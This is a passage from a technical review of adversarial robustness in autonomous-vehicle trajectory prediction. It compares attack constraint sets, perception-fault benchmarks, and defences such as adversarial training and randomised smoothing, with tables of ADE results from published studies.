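| Largest shift | 1 m by default | 0.9 m | No fixed limit; smallest possible |
| Physical limits | Speed, acceleration and its rate of change | Acceleration and curvature | Check against a vehicle model |
| Search method | Gradient or particle swarm | Gradient | Moves along the threshold |
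| Budget per scene | 100 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 queries |
| Objective | ADE, FDE or one of four directions | ADE, FDE or one of two collision measures | Error above a threshold |
| Score for several paths | Most probable path | Mean of 100 paths | Most probable path |

The number of search steps is informative only if the reader can tell whether more steps would have helped. Li and colleagues show one attack in which the measured change fell from 9.48 m to 4.74 m after one query, 1.20 m after 24 and 0.29 m after 2,007. Most of the improvement usually came within the first 300 queries. Plotting the measured change against the number of queries shows whether the search had levelled off, although it may have done so at a poor solution. Running the search from several random starting points and with more than one objective is a further check.

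*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) reviews 17 papers on evaluating or improving robustness. It distinguishes tests on selected parts of the data from tests on altered data, much like Zhang and colleagues' "hard scenarios or adversarial examples". The most common approach was to use altered data, in testing or in training, and most of the papers measured the result with ADE and FDE.

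Hagenus and colleagues consider ADE and FDE too simple for this purpose. A large ADE need not lead to a collision, and FDE doesn't measure the shape of the path before its endpoint. Both are also calculated from individual positions rather than the full range of futures that a model predicts. Later papers report more measures. The 2025 study by Schumann and colleagues uses eight, including collision rates, the size of the changes and the acceleration they require. Li and colleagues also report the share of predicted paths that leave the road.

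### Random noise and ordinary faults

A search is worthwhile only if it reveals more than ordinary bad input would. The fairest comparison is with random changes within the same limits. In the constant-velocity example, if both shifts are drawn uniformly from −0.2 m to 0.2 m, the average ADE is about 0.54 m, a third of the 1.6 m that the search finds. The gap should be wider for a model that uses more past positions, because random shifts partly cancel out, while the search selects shifts that all move the prediction in the same direction.

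Real faults are often larger than the changes in an attack. In *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (2023), Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO and Eindhoven University of Technology tested four models on Waymo's data. They simulated three faults that they had met when running prediction models in a vehicle: a missing road map, a road user detected only once before the forecast, and a badly wrong heading measurement. They chose extreme versions, such as a heading error of 90 degrees. The table gives the mean minADE in metres.

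| Model | Original data | No map | One observation | Heading off by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 |
| LSTM | 5.16 | 5.16 | 9.44 | 23.45 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 18.74 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 | 2.49 | 20.70 |

The 90-degree heading error raised MultiPath++'s minADE by 1,445%, far more than the average rise in Zhang and colleagues' attacks. These networks rotate the whole scene to match the road user's heading before processing it, so a wrong heading misrotates everything else. The constant-velocity model doesn't use the heading and was unaffected. These results don't show that ordinary faults are worse than attacks, because a 90-degree error is a much larger change than a 1 m shift. The benchmark measures how much a known fault increases prediction error, whereas an attack tests how small a change can be and still cause a large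 error.

Some individual forecasts improved when the map was missing, so the averages mix gains and losses. To Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, these improvements suggest that the models had not learned the right relationships between the road and the traffic. Retraining on copies of the data with the same faults restored much of the lost accuracy in most cases, but the researchers doubt that anyone could list every possible fault in advance. An adversarial search has an advantage here because the tester specifies only the limits, and the search finds the harmful pattern within them.

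Real perception software produces many small faults at once. In *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) replaced the clean object histories in nuScenes with the output of detection and tracking systems, then ran two forecasting models, AgentFormer and LaPred, without retraining them. With a smaller version of the camera-based tracker MUTR3D, minADE rose from 1.89 m to 3.99 m for AgentFormer and from 1.21 m to 2.24 m for LaPred.

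Those figures cover only the vehicles that the tracker found. Xu and colleagues also used a form of mean average precision that counts missed and falsely detected vehicles as errors, and LaPred's score on this measure fell from 0.757 to 0.152. Confusing one vehicle with another added little error. When LaPred received true positions but a tracker had to match them to vehicles, its minADE rose only to 1.35 m.

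Plausible but wrong input can increase prediction error more than missing input does. AgentFormer had a minADE of 1.85 m with the true map, 2.75 m with an empty map, and 3.13 m and 3.25 m with maps that two other systems had estimated from camera images.

The camera-based systems misplaced the vehicles they detected by about 0.6 m on average. This is three times Zhang and colleagues' tighter limit of 0.2 m, so an automated vehicle may routinely receive position errors larger than the shifts that raised ADE by 86%. A tracker may repeat the same mistake for several frames, so perception errors are not purely random, although they are not optimised to mislead a model either. A tester could measure how close real errors come to the worst case by running the same model on the same scenes with random, real and optimised errors of equal size.

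## Deciding which adversarial trajectories are realistic

The worst-case error depends on the constraint set $C$, which determines the altered paths allowed in the search. A tester can make any model look bad by allowing paths that no car could follow, or make it look robust by allowing hardly any change. A useful constraint set excludes impossible paths but keeps rare ones, and researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart.

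### Limits taken from the recordings

Zhang and colleagues set physical limits separately for each dataset, at three standard deviations from the mean. The table shows the largest values allowed.

| Dataset | Speed (m/s) | Lengthwise acceleration (m/s²) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | 21.1 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| NGSIM | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| nuScenes | 17.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

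The limit on longitudinal acceleration is nearly seven times as high for Apolloscape as for NGSIM, although cars can brake about equally hard in both places. An emergency stop at 8 m/s² is within the Apolloscape limit but exceeds the limits for NGSIM and nuScenes. A search for adversarial trajectories on those two datasets would therefore exclude some of the most dangerous maneuvers that real drivers make.

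In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) objected that dataset statistics are too coarse to separate realistic paths from unrealistic ones. They pointed out that the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car reaches, so some of the recorded tracks must be wrong.

This example is weaker than it looks, because 20 m/s² is the maximum in the raw data, whereas Zhang and colleagues' limit for nuScenes was 2.6 m/s², which any car can reach. Two of Cao and colleagues' other criticisms are stronger. nuScenes gives positions only every half second, and accelerations calculated from such widely spaced points are averages, which can be much lower than the peak.

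The other criticism is that the limits do not cover the curvature of the path (one divided by the turning radius), which depends directly on the steering angle. A slow car could therefore turn almost on the spot without exceeding the limit on sideways acceleration. A car with speed $v$ and sideways acceleration $a$ follows a circle of radius $v^2/a$, so at 1 m/s the nuScenes limit allows a radius of about 1.1 m, while an ordinary car needs about 5 m.

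### Altering acceleration and steering instead of positions

Cao and colleagues' method, AdvDO, alters how the car drives and then works out where it would have gone. It uses the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. Given the position $(x,y)$, heading $\theta$, speed $v$, acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$ at one moment, the model computes the state a short time $\Delta t$ later:

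$$v' = v + a\,\Delta t \qquad \theta' = \theta + v\kappa\,\Delta t \qquad x' = x + v\cos\theta\,\Delta t \qquad y' = y + v\sin\theta\,\Delta t$$

The method has four steps:

1. Fill the gaps between the recorded positions with straight lines, which gives a dense but jerky path.
2. Calculate the acceleration and curvature at each point of that path.
3. Adjust these values until the path passes close to the recorded positions and stays within the physical limits of a vehicle.
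4. Change the accelerations and curvatures by gradient search to increase the prediction error, and recompute the positions after each change.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and the search adds a curvature of 0.01 per metre for one second. The car drifts 0.5 m sideways and turns by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. A model that extends this heading in a straight line for three more seconds will place the car another 3 m to the side. The manoeuvre is gentle, with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s². Each change to the steering affects all later positions, so the path cannot zigzag as it could if the search shifted each position separately.

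Written as a quantity to maximise, the objective in step 4 is the prediction error minus three penalties:

$$E\bigl(f(X_{\text{adv}}),Y\bigr) - \alpha\,P_{\text{near}} - \beta\,P_{\text{path}} - \gamma\,P_{\text{phys}}$$

$P_{\text{near}}$ grows as the car approaches other road users, $P_{\text{path}}$ grows with the car's distance from its original path, relative to a tolerance of 1 m, and $P_{\text{phys}}$ keeps speed, heading, acceleration and curvature within range. $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights of the penalties. Because the distance from the path is only penalized, a trajectory can exceed the 1 m tolerance, unlike Zhang and colleagues' limit, which applies to every position.

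In one version, Cao and colleagues fixed the car's state at the start of the recorded history and let everything after that change. In the other, they fixed its state at the moment of the forecast, so the altered path had to end with the recorded position, heading and speed.

### Loose limits and weak searches

Cao and colleagues compared these versions with Zhang and colleagues' search on all 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. They also ran that search with corrected limits, which used real vehicle values and restricted curvature. The table shows the results for AgentFormer with a map.

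| Attack | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Miss rate | Paths breaking the curvature limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 3.81 | 28.2% | 0% |
| Old search, old limits | 2.34 | 4.78 | 34.3% | 10% |
| Old search, corrected limits | 1.88 | 3.89 | 29.2% | 0% |
| AdvDO, state at forecast fixed | 2.23 | 4.54 | 34.5% | 0% |
| AdvDO, state at start fixed | 3.39 | 5.75 | 44.0% | 0% |

Correcting the limits, which had been too loose, cut the old search's increase in ADE from 0.51 m to 0.05 m. Nine-tenths of the original increase therefore seems to have come from paths that a car could not drive.

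However, only 10% of the old paths broke the curvature limit. For those paths alone to explain the drop, their errors would have to fall by an average of 4.6 m. Some other paths may have broken the acceleration limits, but Cao and colleagues did not count those violations. It also seems likely that the corrected search got stuck, since one bend that is too sharp makes it shrink all the shifts on the path.

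AdvDO's result supports this explanation. It raised ADE by 85% with no curvature violations, whereas the corrected old search raised it by 3%. An evaluator who had corrected the limits but kept the old search would have concluded that AgentFormer was robust. AdvDO had a softer position tolerance, so the two searches' constraints were not exactly the same, but that seems unlikely to account for a difference of 1.5 m.

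The other three models, AgentFormer without a map and Trajectron++ with and without one, showed the same pattern. The corrected old search added at most 0.07 m to their ADE, while the stronger version of AdvDO added 1.3 to 1.6 m. A small adversarial error can therefore mean that the model is robust, that the limits are strict or that the search is weak, and the error alone is not enough to tell which.

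### Whether the car could still drive its recorded future

An altered path can respect every physical limit and still produce a meaningless error. Schumann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driver who intends to turn left across the path of an automated vehicle. The search alters the driver's approach so that the model predicts the car will go straight, and the error is measured as the distance between that prediction and the recorded left turn. But the altered approach may leave the car too fast or too badly placed to turn left. The car would then have to go straight, and the prediction scored as a large error would be correct.

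Zhang and colleagues partly guarded against this by also applying their limits to the three recorded positions after the altered part, so the car had to rejoin its recorded path within the limits. This check protects less where the limits are loose, as on Apolloscape.

The version of AdvDO that fixes the state at the moment of the forecast avoids the problem, because a car with the same position, heading and speed as in the recording can still drive the recorded future. That version raised ADE by 15% to 32% across the four models, compared with 70% to 85% for the other version. But it is stricter than necessary, because a car 10 cm further left can usually still make the same turn. The worst-case increase with a reachable future is therefore at least as large as the increase this version found.

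Schumann and colleagues alter both the past and future paths. Their search changes acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and curvature by at most 0.05 per metre, and it rules out turns tighter than a 5 m radius. Each past position must stay within 0.9 m of the recorded position at the same moment. The future path must stay within 0.9 m of the recorded path, but the car may drive along it faster or slower. A penalty of $-\ln(0.9-d)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres, enforces both distance limits because it grows without limit as $d$ approaches 0.9. If a step would still exceed a limit, the search halves the step until it fits.

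The test used Trajectron++ to predict simulated left turns at a moment when the oncoming automated vehicle could barely stop in time. The model forecast 1.2 seconds ahead from 1.2 seconds of history. The results below are for searches that maximised ADE. The last column gives the largest shift of any past position in each scene, averaged over scenes.

| What the search altered | ADE (m) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) | Largest past shift (m) |
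|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Positions | 4.045 | 53.4 | 0.77 |
| Positions, with limits like Zhang and colleagues' | 3.073 | 49.4 | 0.71 |
| Acceleration and curvature | 1.030 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Acceleration and curvature, future also limited | 0.250 | 0.9 | 0.15 |

The searches that shifted positions produced average accelerations of about five times gravity and turning radii of about 5 cm. Much of this comes from the sampling rate. With positions 0.1 seconds apart, as they are here, moving one of them 10 cm out of line changes the acceleration at that point by 2 × 0.1 / 0.1², or 20 m/s². At nuScenes' half-second spacing, the same shift changes it by only 0.8 m/s². A position limit of 1 m therefore allows much larger accelerations when positions are sampled more often.

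The limits modelled on those of Zhang and colleagues hardly helped, but they were tested on unfavourable data. The simulator data include several collisions, whose extreme accelerations and curvatures loosen any limit based on the dataset. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a quantile of the recorded values instead.

The last row also understates the worst case. Under the same limits on past and future, a search for the largest FDE produced an ADE of 0.581 m, about five times the clean error.

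Schumann and colleagues also still measure the error against the recorded future, even though the altered car would drive a slightly different one. A more consistent definition would compare the forecast with the future that belongs to the altered past:

$$e^{*} = \max_{(\delta_X,\,\delta_Y)\in C} E\bigl(f(X+\delta_X),\,Y+\delta_Y\bigr)$$

This definition works only if $C$ closely limits the possible futures. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and could brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s². After three seconds it might be 6 m ahead or 43.5 m ahead, so any single forecast could be wrong by nearly 19 m. This error depends only on what the car can do, so it doesn't measure the quality of the model.

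Another of Schumann and colleagues' searches has this problem. It looks for a future that collides with the automated vehicle while the forecast barely changes. When it altered acceleration and curvature and did not require the future to stay near the recorded path, it succeeded in 72% of scenes. The largest shift in the past path averaged only 5 to 7 cm. Schumann and colleagues consider this more dangerous than fooling a vehicle into braking, and it probably is. But a past that barely differs from a safe driver's contains almost no sign of the coming collision, so most of these failures reflect an unpredictable driver more than a weak model.

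Attacks can still cause large errors when their physics and future motion are constrained. In Schumann and colleagues' 2026 roundabout tests, the same constrained attack increased Trajectron++'s error 43-fold. Their left-turn results alone would have suggested that realistic attacks do only moderate harm.

### Traffic rules and normal behaviour

A path can be physically possible even if no sane driver would take it. To check AdvDO's paths for this problem, Cao and colleagues drew them on maps with lanes and crosswalks and showed them to five people with driving licences. On average, the participants judged that 2.2 of the 50 paths (4.4%) broke a traffic rule.

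This is reassuring about rules, but the study is small, and with 50 paths a true rate of 10% would still be compatible with the result. Cao and colleagues do not report how many unaltered paths, or paths from the old search, the same people would have rejected, so the 4.4% has no baseline. The question also covered only rule violations, so it would miss a car that speeds up and slows down every half second within its lane, which most people would find odd.

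Cao and colleagues also tried to measure changes in behaviour without human judges. They calculated how strongly the altered car's path would affect the plans of nearby vehicles and compared this with the effect of the recorded path. The change was 2.33 for the old search, 1.34 for the stronger version of AdvDO and 1.12 for the version with a fixed final state. By this measure AdvDO preserves the original behaviour better, although a path could leave other vehicles' plans unchanged and still look strange.

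### Likelihood under a learned traffic model

A tester can train a model on recorded traffic and use it to estimate how likely a path is, instead of writing rules for normal driving. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a system called STRIVE. The system leaves the past unchanged and alters the future movements of the surrounding vehicles until one of them collides with the vehicle under test. It therefore tests planning more than prediction, but the same problem of realism arises.

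STRIVE's traffic model, trained on nuScenes, represents each vehicle's future by a short list of numbers, $z^i$. A decoder turns these numbers into a drivable path by means of a bicycle model, and another part of the network estimates how probable they are given the vehicle's past and the map. The search changes the numbers to bring about a collision, and pays a penalty for improbable ones:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i \log p\bigl(z^i \mid X, \text{map}\bigr)$$

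The weight $\gamma^i$ is close to zero for the vehicle that is about to collide. Rempe and colleagues introduced it because their training data contain no collisions, and a large penalty made collisions hard to generate. The likelihood term therefore keeps the other vehicles realistic but barely constrains the colliding one. That vehicle's motion must still follow the bicycle model, and a further penalty applies if it leaves the drivable area or hits others.

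Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that alters a single vehicle's acceleration and uses no learned traffic model. Their table of results covers only scenes where both methods caused a collision with a vehicle that replays its recorded path.

| Measure | No traffic model | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of the colliding vehicle (m/s²) | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| Colliding vehicle leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
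| Distance to the most similar recorded path (m) | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Collision was avoidable | 73.4% | 83.5% |

STRIVE's paths also had a much higher likelihood under its own traffic model, but this is weak evidence of realism because STRIVE uses that model to find the paths. The comparisons in the table depend less on the model. Even so, about one colliding vehicle in nine left the drivable area.

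The last row comes from a check that would be useful in other adversarial tests. After finding a collision, STRIVE keeps the other vehicles on their paths and searches for a path that would have let the vehicle under test avoid it. If it finds none, Rempe and colleagues discard the scene. A crash that the vehicle could not have avoided, for example because several others boxed it in, doesn't help developers improve its driving.

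Cao and colleagues criticise STRIVE for generating unlikely scenes, such as a car driving on the wrong side of the road. They consider this a basic weakness of learned traffic models, since the recordings used for training contain almost only safe driving. But wrong-way driving does happen, although rarely, and a strict likelihood limit would also remove the red-light runners that a safety test needs. If the training data contain no dangerous manoeuvres, the model cannot be used to distinguish rare manoeuvres from unrealistic ones.

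*RiskFlow* (2026) lists a series of more recent generators that address this with diffusion models, which refine random noise step by step into traffic. The tester can steer each step towards danger. Park and colleagues' GALTraj also steers a diffusion model. *RiskFlow* itself replaces the many steps with a single one, to save computing time and avoid accumulating errors.

In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid adversarial optimisation because it often produces unrealistic behaviour. Their model learns to turn ordinary scenes into dangerous ones by matching the distribution of dangerous examples from both simulation and real driving, so the realism of the results depends partly on the simulator. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes adversarial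 methods as still the dominant approach and contrasts them with methods based on recorded data or on expert knowledge, such as traffic rules and accident statistics.

The AdvScene system in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) generates only the starting scene, with each vehicle's position and goal. A simulator then plays the scene out with fixed driver models. A reward for dangerous outcomes trains the generator to find starting scenes that lead to them. Because the system does not alter the drivers' behaviour to create danger, it answers part of the complaint about unnatural behaviour. However, the starting scene may be one that could not have arisen in traffic, and the fixed driver models may not behave like people.

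### The objection that nobody drives like this

Zhang and colleagues generate adversarial paths that are unusual because their acceleration changes often. They argue that the few ordinary paths with this pattern are indistinguishable from adversarial ones, so they regard the attack as a way of finding the "worst but realistic cases of prediction".

Their own detector provides a rough test of this reply. It flags a path as adversarial if the variance of its acceleration exceeds a threshold. On Apolloscape, it caught 88% of adversarial paths and wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones. Frequent changes of acceleration are therefore fairly common in recorded traffic, perhaps partly because of noise in the tracks. If one path in 10,000 were adversarial, only about one in 3,000 flagged paths would actually be adversarial.

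But the overlap is in a single feature, the variance of acceleration. Two paths can have the same variance even if only one has its changes in acceleration timed to mislead the model. A detector that looked at the whole path might separate the two groups much better. The 27% therefore makes it plausible that ordinary drivers sometimes produce harmful paths, but it doesn't show how often. A tester could use the rare-event methods described earlier to find out.

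How much the objection matters depends on what is supposed to have altered the path.

| Cause of the alteration | Suitable limits | Is the recorded future still valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile driver | What the vehicle can physically do | Only if the car can still reach it |
| Unusual but innocent driving | Physical limits and likelihood in real traffic | Only if the car can still reach it |
| Tracking error | Size and pattern of the tracker's real errors | Yes |

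The objection that nobody drives like this doesn't rule out a trajectory when the test is about a hostile driver, since the attacker might, as Zhang and colleagues assume, let software steer the car along the computed path. The objection is strongest when the test is about everyday safety. A tester then has to decide how unlikely a path can be and still count, which resembles the legal question of what is "reasonably foreseeable".

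Even physical limits should not apply to trajectories that represent tracking errors. The car drove normally and only its measured positions are wrong, so its recorded future remains the correct answer. No car can move 50 cm sideways in a tenth of a second, but a prediction model may well receive a measured path with such a jump if the tracker does not smooth it out.

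## Whether average and worst-case accuracy go together

The few published comparisons suggest that ranking models by average error often gives a different order from ranking them by error under attack, so average error alone may not be enough to choose a model. The comparisons don't establish how much accuracy on unaltered data a model must lose to become more robust.

### Rankings with and without an attack

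The clearest reversal in model ranking is in the 2026 roundabout results of Schumann and colleagues. Without a defence, Trajectron++'s error is less than a quarter of ADAPT's on unaltered data, but more than seven times ADAPT's under the 25 cm attack. On the simulated left turns (L-GAP), Trajectron++ is more accurate both on unaltered data and at every attack limit.

The attacks don't strictly prove the roundabout reversal, because a search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. ADAPT's true worst-case error could be larger than the 0.655 m that the search found, but it would have to be more than seven times as large to reach Trajectron++'s 4.989 m.

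Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between Trajectron++ and FQA, a simpler model, on two of their three datasets. The table gives the ADE in metres, with attacks limited to 1 m.

| Model and dataset | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| FQA, Apolloscape | 2.37 | 5.64 |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 1.31 | 7.11 |
| FQA, NGSIM | 5.44 | 7.05 |
| Trajectron++, NGSIM | 2.31 | 9.64 |

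In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (May 2026), Mohan, Xie and colleagues trained three models on recordings from German city junctions and ran them in a test car without letting them steer it. The models forecast the ego vehicle's path, not those of other road users. All three had a similar clean ADE, about 5 or 6 cm. The table gives their ADE in metres under a ten-step gradient attack, with the mean over the three junctions added.

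| Model | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 3.24 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.58 |
| Transformer | 3.71 | 3.28 | 3.73 | 3.57 |
| Adversarial imitation learning | 3.60 | 3.90 | 3.24 | 3.58 |

Mohan and colleagues conclude that models with similar clean accuracy can differ greatly in robustness, but their figures support a weaker claim. Although the models differ by up to 0.6 m at a single junction, each is the best at one of the three junctions, and their means are within about 1 cm of each other. Clean accuracy did not reveal how much the error would rise, which was about sixtyfold for every model.

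The attack is also hard to relate to real driving. It could change each of the 97 input numbers by up to 0.05. A change of that size is 5 cm for a position and about 3 degrees for a heading, but it has no physical meaning for the entries that only mark whether an object is present.

### Why a more accurate model can be more sensitive

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the information each model uses. FQA forecasts mainly from the last two positions, so changing the earlier ones has little effect. Trajectron++ also uses speed, acceleration and other features calculated from the whole path. These features make it more accurate on ordinary data, but changing any position alters them.

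Two simple forecasts can illustrate this. The constant-velocity model from the earlier example extends a line through the last two positions, half a second apart. A constant-acceleration model fits a curve through the last three. Suppose a car brakes steadily at 2 m/s², and a tester may shift each past position forwards or backwards by up to 0.2 m. At step $k$, the largest error that the shifts can add is

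$$0.2\,(2k+1)\ \text{m for constant velocity} \qquad\qquad 0.2\,(2k^2+4k+1)\ \text{m for constant acceleration}$$

Averaged over the six steps of a three-second forecast, the results are:

| Forecast | ADE, unaltered (m) | Worst-case ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Constant acceleration | 0 | 9.1 |

The constant-acceleration forecast has no error on the unaltered path because it includes the car's braking, which the other forecast leaves out. Using acceleration also gives it the larger worst-case error, because the shifts change the car's apparent acceleration by 3.2 m/s² and the model projects that change three seconds ahead.

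A more accurate model is not always more sensitive to attack, because it can also improve by using information that a hostile driver cannot change, such as a map. When Zhang and colleagues gave Trajectron++ a map, its error fell on both unaltered and attacked data. The difference in average error between two models is therefore not enough to predict which is more robust, because the source of the extra accuracy also matters.

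### Data augmentation and path smoothing

The simplest defence is data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the data to the training set. Zhang and colleagues made random changes to half of the training paths, within the same limits as the attack. This reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack by 24%.

They also tried smoothing the path before passing it to the model, replacing each position with the mean of itself and its two neighbours. If an attacker shifts three successive positions 20 cm left, right and left, the middle one ends up only about 7 cm off. But averaging also blurs the start of a real turn.

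The table shows the change in error on Apolloscape, averaged over three models. The attacker knew about each defence and took it into account.

| Defence | Error under attack | Error on unaltered data |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and smoothing, with retraining | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing all paths, without retraining | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only suspicious paths, without retraining | −12% | +6% |

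Smoothing every path without retraining reduces accuracy on unattacked paths the most, because the model then receives smoother paths than the ones it learned from. The third defence limits this loss by smoothing only paths whose acceleration varies unusually. Even the best of the three leaves most of the error that the attack added. The attack raised the ADE on Apolloscape by 239%, so a cut of 26% would still leave it at about two and a half times the error without an attack.

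### Adversarial training

Random changes seldom resemble the worst ones. Adversarial training therefore runs an attack during training. For each batch of examples, a short search finds harmful shifts $\delta$ within the constraint set $C$, and the training step then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the resulting loss $L$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\delta\in C}\ L\bigl(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,Y\bigr)$$

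In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that this plain version works poorly for models that produce several paths by random sampling. They identified three problems, and their method, RobustTraj, addresses each.

1. Random sampling makes the gradient unreliable, which weakens the attacks used in training. RobustTraj attacks the forecast that results from the most likely sample.
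2. The attacks keep changing as the model learns, so the model may learn to ignore the past path. RobustTraj also trains on the unaltered path and penalises any difference between the network's internal summaries, $h$, of the altered and unaltered paths.
3. Adversarial training tends to fit its examples too closely. RobustTraj adds new training paths generated with a bicycle model, so that a real car could drive them.

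With a weight $\beta$ of 0.1 on the penalty, each training step reduces

$$L\bigl(f_\theta(X+\delta),Y\bigr) + L\bigl(f_\theta(X),Y\bigr) + \beta\,\lVert h(X+\delta)-h(X)\rVert$$

The table gives the best-of-five ADE for the model AgentFormer on nuScenes, in metres, with a limit of 0.5 m on each shift.

| Training | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 |
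| Augmentation and smoothing, as in Zhang and colleagues | 2.17 | 4.14 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 |

Cao, Xu and colleagues report that their training method reduces error under attack by 46% and raises error on unaltered data by 2.6%. Plain adversarial training reduces error under attack by only 25% and raises error on unaltered data by 35%. The amount of accuracy lost on unaltered data when a model is trained for robustness therefore depends heavily on the training method.

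In tests on a smaller version of AgentFormer, nearly all the gain in robustness comes from training with the improved attack, and the rest of the method mostly recovers accuracy lost on unaltered data. With ordinary training, the model's error is 2.05 m on unaltered data and 6.86 m under attack. Training with the improved attack alone changes these to 2.61 m and 3.88 m. The other additions lower the error under attack only a little further, to 3.69 m, but they bring the error on unaltered data back down to 2.14 m.

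The 46% reduction also depends on the attack used in the test. The main attack limits only how far each position can move, so it can produce paths that no car could drive. Under Zhang and colleagues' attack, which also has physical limits, RobustTraj reduces AgentFormer's error from 2.62 m to 2.14 m, or by 18%. The reduction is smaller mainly because this attack adds less error. RobustTraj removes about 70% of that added error, compared with about 75% under the main attack.

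The value of this trade-off depends on how often harmful inputs occur. RobustTraj adds 0.05 m to the average error in ordinary scenes and removes 2.36 m in attacked ones, so it lowers the overall mean only if more than about one scene in 48 contains an input as harmful as the main attack. For the more limited attack, the threshold is one in 11. Such inputs are presumably much rarer in traffic, so someone who cares only about mean error in metres should reject the defence, even though it adds little error in ordinary scenes. The argument for using it has to be that large errors do disproportionate harm.

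### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the forecasts:

$$g(X) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

An attack relies on a precise pattern of shifts, and the noise disrupts that pattern. The method works with an existing model, although developers can also train the model on noisy paths. Schumann and colleagues averaged 20 copies. They added the noise either to the positions or to the vehicle's control inputs, such as its acceleration. Adding it to the control inputs makes impossible turns less likely. The table shows some of their results under the 0.25 m attack, as ADE in metres. The noise level $\sigma$ is 0.25 m unless stated otherwise.

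| Model and dataset | Smoothing | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | None | 0.116 | 4.989 |
| | Position noise, also in training | 0.300 | 1.171 |
| | Control noise, also in training | 0.376 | 0.487 |
| | Control noise of 1 m, testing only | 0.793 | 10.604 |
| ADAPT, rounD | None | 0.537 | 0.655 |
| | Control noise, testing only | 0.494 | 0.541 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.473 | 0.663 |
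| | Position noise, testing only | 0.471 | 0.637 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | None | 1.169 | 1.867 |
| | Control noise, testing only | 1.164 | 1.509 |

According to the paper's abstract, smoothing improves robustness "without compromising accuracy in non-adversarial settings". This is true for three of the four combinations at their best settings. For Trajectron++ on the roundabouts, all 12 smoothed versions have a clean error of at least 0.300 m, about 2.6 times the original model's error. Schumann and colleagues note this exception in their discussion of the results, but they conclude that there is "at most a marginal reduction in accuracy".

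The exception matters because it is also the case where the attack did by far the most damage. Smoothing with control noise cuts that damage by nine-tenths but triples the clean error. The increase is only 0.26 m, and the defended Trajectron++ is still more accurate than the undefended ADAPT on unaltered data. It is also more accurate under the 0.25 m and 0.5 m attacks, although ADAPT stays ahead at 1 m. So a defence can undo a rank reversal with little loss of clean accuracy, and a comparison of undefended models may not identify the better choice for a vehicle that will use a defence.

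Adding more noise can increase the error under attack. Control noise of 1 m doubles this error for Trajectron++ on the roundabouts, to 10.6 m, probably because the training data contained no paths this distorted. Training the model with the same noise reduces the error to 0.892 m.

The gains on L-GAP are smaller. With the 0.25 m limit, ADAPT's error under attack falls by 19%, but Trajectron++'s falls by only 4%, and by less than 2% with the looser limits. Schumann and colleagues also tried several settings for each model, and choosing the best one from the test results makes smoothing look somewhat better than it would on new data. Cao, Xu and colleagues note that random sampling makes gradients unreliable. A gradient search against a smoothed model could therefore miss stronger attacks, which may also make the defence look better than it is.

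### Certified bounds

Certification, unlike an attack, gives an upper bound on how far the forecast can move under any change to the input within a stated limit. In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) used randomised smoothing to derive such bounds for pedestrian forecasts.

Their median version runs the model on noisy copies of the input and takes the median of each forecast coordinate. Let $q_p(X)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts fall, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For every change $\delta$ whose total length is at most $R$, the smoothed forecast $g$ satisfies

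$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X)\ \le\ g(X+\delta)\ \le\ q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X)$$

If $R$ equals $\sigma$, the limits are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy forecasts.

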